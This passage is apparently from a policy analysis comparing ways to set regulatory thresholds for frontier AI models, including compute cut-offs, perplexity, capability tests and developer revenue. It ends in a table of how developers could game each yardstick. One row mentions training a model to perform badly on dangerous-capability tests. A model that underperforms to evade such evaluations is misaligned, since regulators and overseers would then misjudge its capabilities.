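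backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the disclosed figure includes post-training and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a single tenfold cut to the threshold restores the old coverage for only about a year. Legislators could write a series of cuts into the law, but they would have to guess the rate. A threshold of 10^26 cut tenfold a year would reach 10^23 after three years. If compute requirements had fallen only threefold a year, the right figure would be about 4 × 10^24, and the law would cover many models too weak to matter. If the law instead cut the threshold threefold a year while requirements fell tenfold, it would be 37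 times too high after three years. A schedule also could not respond to a sudden hundredfold gain in efficiency.

A threshold set at a fraction of the largest training run adjusts automatically, but it depends on a figure companies usually keep secret, and one wasteful developer can raise it for everyone. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, a threshold at a tenth of Grok 4's training compute would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 would have only just exceeded it, although it scored higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index. A new method would lower the threshold if the biggest companies used it to shrink their runs. If they used it with all their chips instead, the threshold would stay high, and smaller developers using the method would fall below it.

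### The yardsticks side by side

| Yardstick | Known before training? | Follows gains in sample efficiency? | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | No, if the gains also save compute | Distil a teacher whose compute does not count |
| Perplexity | Only as a forecast from smaller runs | Yes for broad models, probably not for narrow specialists | Make predictions worse on purpose, or shift effort to reinforcement learning |
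| Capability score after post-training | No | Yes | Hold back some training until after the test |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | No | Yes, if somebody tests the model | Train the model to do badly, or teach it the skill later |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Unaffected, but misses new companies | Give models away, or train them in a separate company |
| Developer's research spending | Yes | Unaffected, but misses small teams | Book research under other headings |
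| Compute threshold cut on a schedule | Yes | Only at the rate lawmakers guessed | Finish a run just before the next cut |
| Threshold relative to the largest run | Yes, if developers disclose their largest runs | Only if the leaders shrink their runs | Understate FLOP, or benefit from a rival's wasteful run |
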